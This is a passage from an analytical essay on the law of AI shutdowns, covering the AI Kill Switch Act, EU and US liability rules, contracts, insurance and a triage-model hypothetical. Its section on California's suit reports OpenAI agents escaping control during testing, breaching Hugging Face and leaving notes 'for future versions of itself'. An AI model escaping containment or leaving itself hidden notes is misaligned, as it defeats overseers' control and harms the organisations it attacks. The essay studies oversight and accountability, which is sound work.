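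Opponents also expect the switch to create new dangers. O'Grady (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government promoted in the 1990s, with a built-in way for the authorities to read users' messages. The comparison is only partly fair because the Clipper Chip depended on government access to the keys, whereas the bill leaves the shutdown controls with the company and gives the government the power to order their use. Attackers could still target those controls, so the operator has to protect them like any other shutdown path.

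### Politics, fairness and compensation

The June order came during a feud between the government and Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. When Commerce acted, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated and recalled that he had "kicked" Anthropic out of the Pentagon. The government reportedly had no plans to control other companies' models with similar abilities. This does not prove that the motive was political. Sacks described the order as a reluctant last resort, and the government lifted it within three weeks. But because Commerce kept its reasons secret, it could not show that it would have treated a friendlier company the same way.

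Officials are still interested in export controls. In October 2026, Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said that the controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). He also ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon. A power that officials can use to discipline companies in general is harder to defend as a safety measure, because a company may give way on unrelated matters to avoid an order.

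Equal treatment is the best practical protection. If the government has to apply the same published test to every model with the same abilities, it cannot single out one developer without explaining why it left the others alone. In June, such a rule would have forced Commerce to stop either several companies' models or none. The AI Kill Switch Act provides some of this protection, since its definitions apply to all covered companies and each order requires a report to Congress. However, it also exempts from freedom-of-information laws the non-public information that companies submit. Some secrecy is necessary because a full description of a jailbreak would help attackers, but a court or an independent examiner could still see the evidence in private.

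Neither the export rules nor the AI Kill Switch Act compensates a company or its customers for a mistaken order. This gives officials the opposite incentive to the company's, because an official who stops a safe system avoids blame for a disaster while the company and its users bear the cost. Paying for mistakes would make the government consider those costs, but it could also make officials hesitate during a real emergency. Congress could limit payment to cases where a court later finds that the government had no reasonable grounds for the order. The company and its customers would still bear the loss from a mistaken order based on good evidence.

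## Liability and contracts when a shutdown is missed or mistaken

An operator can fail to stop a system that has left its tested parameters, stop one that was working, or stop one for good reason but in a way that does harm. A government can also order the stop. In all four cases, the law treats physical injury very differently from lost money:

| What happened | Who probably pays for injury or damage to private property | Who probably bears lost money |
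|---|---|---|
| The operator should have stopped the system and did not | The maker if the product was defective, and the operator if it was careless | The customer, unless the contract makes the vendor pay |
| The operator stopped it without need | The maker or operator, if the stop was unsafe | Mostly the customer, less any refund |
| The operator was right to stop it, but the stop did harm | The maker if the safe state was defective, and the operator if its fallback was careless | Mostly the customer |
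| A government ordered the stop | The maker or operator, although the maker may be able to blame the order | Vendor and customer each bear their own loss |

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by their defective products, even if they were careful. It was unclear how far the EU's 1985 rules covered software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces them for products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 set that date, because the original wording, "after 9 December", left products first sold on 9 December outside both the old law and the new one.

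The European Union's new *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers software. Its recitals treat an AI provider as a manufacturer and include software that customers access through the cloud. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the law requires or the public has a right to expect. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the maker was careless. The court presumes a defect if the maker withholds evidence it must disclose, or if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of injury. Once the AI Act's duties apply, a high-risk system without a required stop control would probably meet the second condition. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the injured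 person only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The maker can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the Directive, only people can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, or loss of data not used for work. It does not compensate a person wrongly refused a loan by a drifting model, or a company whose agent pays the wrong supplier. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from an AI agent, and that the Directive covers injuries but not lost money.

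The Directive takes effect through national laws, and some are late. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). In mid-2026, the law firm Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. A patient in a country without the new law generally cannot rely on the Directive itself against a private company.

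### Learning, drift and control after sale

A manufacturer can usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence would help the maker of a drifting model, because the model passed its tests when it was new. The European Union's Product Liability Directive removes the defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, or from a lack of updates necessary for safety. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates, so nearly every provider of a hosted model has control.

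Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. Under the European Union's recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes. If a warehouse robot learns to pass too close to people and injures someone, its maker cannot avoid liability by arguing that the robot learned the behaviour in the warehouse.

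A model with frozen weights can also become unsafe, as the COVID-19 mortality model did when vaccination began. The Directive's recitals impose no duty to provide updates, so the maker may decide not to retrain the model, but then risks paying for injuries an update would have prevented. Although the Directive does not order anyone to switch a model off, disabling it may be the cheapest way to avoid these claims.

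The maker still has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect while the maker controlled the product. The test is the most advanced knowledge available, regardless of what the maker knew. If a model predicts deaths within two weeks, its maker could argue that some kinds of drift were undiscoverable for the first two weeks, but this argument would be much weaker after two months. Member states can remove this defence for some products.

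A developer that sells a model's weights outright and cannot update them regains the defence that the product was not defective when sold. Giving up control therefore gives the developer a legal advantage. A court could decide that a dangerous product with no means of correction was already defective on the day of sale, but the injured person would have to argue that.

Customers can also take on a manufacturer's liability. If a hospital substantially modifies a model outside the vendor's control, perhaps by retraining it for a new purpose, and puts it into use, the hospital counts as its manufacturer. A substantial modification also starts a new ten-year period for claims, even if the change comes from the system's continuous learning.

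### American law and the missing stop feature

In the United States, an injured person can sue for negligence but must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under a test Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947, a defendant is careless if they skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. A claim for defective design concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. In many states, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger.

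If a developer left out a feasible shutdown feature, both claims lead to much the same comparison between the feature's cost and the harm it would have prevented. Suppose an automatic stop would have cost $2 million and reduced the chance of a $100 million accident from 5 per cent to 1 per cent. It would have saved $4 million on average, so leaving it out looks careless. But if false trips would have cost another $3 million, the total cost would have exceeded the saving, and the developer has a good defence. The claimant could then try to show that a better threshold would have avoided most of the false trips. Voluntary standards such as IEEE 7009 can serve as evidence of what a careful developer would have built.

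The claimant also has to show that the feature would have worked in time. A monitor that takes ten hours to detect drift would not have protected a patient whom the model harmed six hours after the drift began.

American law is generally more lenient than the new Directive about a seller's duties after a sale. Under an influential summary of US product law, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order required the recall, or if the seller carelessly carried out a voluntary recall. That rule suits a household appliance better than a hosted model, which the vendor still runs every day. A claimant could argue that continuing to run the model was ordinary negligence. American courts also disagree about when software counts as a product.

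Responsibility is harder to divide when a customer has fine-tuned a vendor's model on the customer's own data. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, Nikki Bhargava, a partner at Reed Smith, says that someone then has to work out how the model, the data and the customer's supervision interacted. Bhargava adds that some states will not accept the defence that the AI itself was to blame. California has barred that defence by statute since January 2026.

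### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face, which lasted about two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while testing models it knew to be dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. By then, KQED reported, Hugging Face had detected and shut down the intrusion itself.

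The complaint also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its precautions and obstructed the state's investigation. OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

The state is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and for public nuisance, which concerns interference with rights shared by a community. It is not suing for negligence or defective design. It wants court orders to end the practices, the surrender of any resulting profits, the return of improperly obtained money, and $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both defendants, the penalty would be $400,000,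 though the court could count violations differently. An order requiring better monitoring would probably matter more to OpenAI than a fine of that size.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI's answer that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. The company says it published a technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also objects that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. That objection is relevant to fairness, but a court can find a whole industry's precautions inadequate. The repairs are more relevant to whether the court still needs to issue orders than to whether OpenAI was careful enough in July.

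The new EU Directive would give Hugging Face no claim in a similar case, because Hugging Face is a company and the experimental models had never been on the market. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). One of them wants it to cover testing and development. Their centre-right opponents consider the AI Act sufficient.

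### Stop rights, service guarantees and force majeure

When a vendor shuts down a working system, its customers' losses are mostly financial. The Directive does not cover those losses, and American courts usually reject claims for purely financial loss outside a contract, so who pays depends largely on the contract.

Some customers already ask AI vendors for the right to stop a system, according to TechTarget. They cannot themselves shut down a model that runs in someone else's data centre, and large companies do not always know when a vendor has switched on an AI feature in software they already use. A useful clause would specify who can order a shutdown, how quickly the vendor must comply, whether the customer can slow or restrict the system instead, and whether fees continue during a shutdown. The right also brings some legal risk, because a hospital that could have stopped a drifting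 model and did not will find it harder to put all the blame on the vendor.

Vendors often guarantee a minimum level of availability. A guarantee of 99.9 per cent allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. If the service is down for longer, the vendor usually credits part of the bill. For a hospital that pays €20,000 a month, a 10 per cent credit is worth €2,000, while extra staff to cover a three-day shutdown might cost €30,000.

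A guarantee that counts safety stops as failures gives the vendor a reason to delay them. If it excludes every stop the vendor labels a safety stop, the vendor can label an ordinary breakdown as one. The parties could exclude only stops that follow a trigger written down in advance, and require the vendor to show from its logs that the system had reached that trigger.

If a government orders the shutdown, the vendor will probably rely on a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of an event outside its control. These clauses often list acts of government. After an order like the one against Fable 5, a customer might argue that the vendor's own weak safeguards provoked it. The commercial code that American states use for sales of goods excuses a seller who complies with a government order in good faith, even if the order later proves invalid. Because a hosted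 model is arguably a service, courts might apply this rule to it only by analogy. Whether the government owes compensation is a separate constitutional question.

If an ordered shutdown injures someone, the European Union's Product Liability Directive gives the maker a defence if the product was defective because it complied with legal requirements. This defence would help a vendor that had to cut off a model immediately, but it would help much less if the order left time for a handover or the product had no safe way to stop.

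### Insurance

Insurance can spread these losses, but ordinary policies are poorly suited to them. Liability insurance typically pays for injury to other people or damage to their property, and traditional business interruption insurance usually requires physical damage, such as from a fire. A hospital whose vendor withdraws a model can lose money without any injury or physical damage. Some cyber policies cover outages, including voluntary shutdowns to limit an attack, but a shutdown due to drift involves no attack. Policies may also exclude losses caused by government orders. Before buying a model, a customer could ask its insurer to state in writing whether its policy covers each of the four cases.

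*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026), a press release aimed at German insurance brokers, warns that the new Directive could expose businesses to further liabilities that their existing policies do not cover. Hosted models are also difficult for insurers because one shutdown can lead to claims from thousands of customers on the same day.

### Keeping logs and weights as evidence

Repairing an AI system after an accident can destroy evidence. Retraining may overwrite the old weights, and cleaning up an agent's memory may delete the note that misled it. The operator should copy the weights, inputs, outputs, alarm thresholds and software versions before making repairs. A model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Storing the copy costs little compared with a lawsuit, but it needs to be protected against theft.

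In the United States, the duty to preserve evidence generally begins when a party can reasonably expect a lawsuit. A confirmed departure from tested parameters followed by an injury would normally be enough. Outsiders can also put a company on notice. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026) announced on 3 August 2026 that Iowa was leading a coalition of 15 states. According to The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*, the states told OpenAI to preserve every record of the Hugging Face breach, including any notes its agent had left "for future versions of itself".

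The AI Act requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months, which is too short for liability claims. Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Claims can arise up to ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A court can order a company to disclose only evidence that it has, so lawfully deleted logs might not lead to a presumption of defect, but a vendor without logs would have little evidence to rebut one. If a product lacks a legally required means of logging, however, the Directive's recitals indicate that this failure by itself should lead the court to presume a defect.

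### A triage model disabled overnight

Suppose a hospital in Munich uses a hosted model covered by the new Directive to sort emergency patients by urgency. The model drifts and ranks some patients with sepsis too low. At 2 a.m. the vendor confirms the drift and disables the model, then sends an e-mail that nobody on the night shift reads. The nurses start sorting patients by hand. In the confusion, a patient with sepsis waits 90 minutes too long and loses a leg.

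The drift was a defect, but it did not cause this injury, because the model was already off. The stop itself does not create a presumption of defect either, since the recitals rule that out for recalls and other safety interventions. The patient would do better to argue that the product was defective because it stopped without an alarm on the ward, a printed list of waiting patients or an older version to take over. The recitals offer some support for this, because under them a product that becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection can be defective. Deliberately disconnecting the model is legally different from losing a connection, but it left the patient in the same danger.

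If the vendor is liable, it cannot reduce what it owes the patient by arguing that the hospital should have practised sorting patients by hand. The Directive does not let a third party's failure reduce a maker's liability to the patient, and no contract can limit that liability. The patient could recover the full amount from the vendor, which could then seek a share from the hospital under national law or their contract. The patient could also sue the hospital for negligence, and a court would look at its training, its staffing and who was supposed to read the vendor's messages.

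The case could depend on the saved weights, because an expert can run the patient's data through the drifted model and see where it would have placed the patient in the queue. If the model would also have caused a 90-minute delay, the vendor can argue that the stop made no difference. If it would have put the patient first, the abrupt stop probably caused the injury.

The vendor was right to stop the model, but not in this way. Suppose that two urgent patients arrive each hour. The drifted model misses 5 per cent of them, nurses with an hour's warning miss 3 per cent, and nurses taken by surprise miss 10 per cent:

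| Vendor's action at 2 a.m. | Expected missed patients by 8 a.m. |
|---|---|
| Disables the model without warning | 1.2 |
| Leaves the model running all night | 0.6 |
| Telephones the ward and disables the model an hour later | 0.4 |

By morning, stopping without warning has done twice as much harm as leaving the model on. Over a week, stopping could still be better than leaving it on, once the nurses had settled into the new routine. But telephoning a warning takes very little effort, and failing to do so would be strong evidence of negligence.

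### Does liability make operators slow to stop?

A company that has to pay for every needless stop may hesitate before a necessary one. The size of this effect depends on how much of the damage from continuing the company would also have to pay. In the earlier example, a faulty model may cause $1 billion of damage, and stopping it costs the provider $20 million and its customers $60 million. Different liability rules change the probability of damage at which the provider gains by stopping:

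| Share of the damage that the provider pays | It bears only its own losses from stopping | It also pays its customers' losses |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 20% | 80% |
| All | 2% | 8% |

The right threshold for stopping is still 8 per cent. The worry is justified for a provider that pays for a tenth of the damage, because having to compensate customers for the stop as well makes its delay far worse. But a provider that pays for all the damage reaches the right threshold only if it also pays for the stop. If the law protected it from customers' claims, it would stop at 2 per cent, and its customers would suffer many unnecessary interruptions.

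Most vendors are probably closer to the top left of the table, because their contracts limit what they owe for an interruption. They therefore have less to fear from liability for a needless stop than from lost revenue and annoyed customers. Legal protection for stops made in good faith would help mainly where a contract promises large payments for interruptions, or where a vendor fears a lawsuit over an injury during the switch.

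Besides the recital on safety interventions, companies already have some protection in US federal courts, which generally do not allow a claimant to use a safety measure taken after an accident as proof of negligence or defect. A company can therefore stop its model after the first injury without the shutdown counting as an admission. However, a seller that begins a voluntary recall can become liable for doing it badly.

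Legislators could protect operators that stop a system because they honestly and reasonably believe it has left its tested parameters. The protection should cover the decision to stop but not carelessness in how they carry it out, or the vendor in Munich would owe nothing for failing to telephone. Operators should also have to record what triggered the stop and keep the evidence. Otherwise, a vendor could call a stop a safety measure when it only wanted to escape an unprofitable contract.

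EU countries have less room to do this. The Directive bars national law from limiting a maker's liability to an injured person, so a national protection could cover financial claims and other claims outside the Directive, but not a patient's claim for a defective product. An operator can protect its own staff in a similar way without a new law, by promising not to punish an employee who stops a system on reasonable evidence and turns out to be wrong. An employee deciding whether to stop a system may worry more about losing their job than about who would win a lawsuit.
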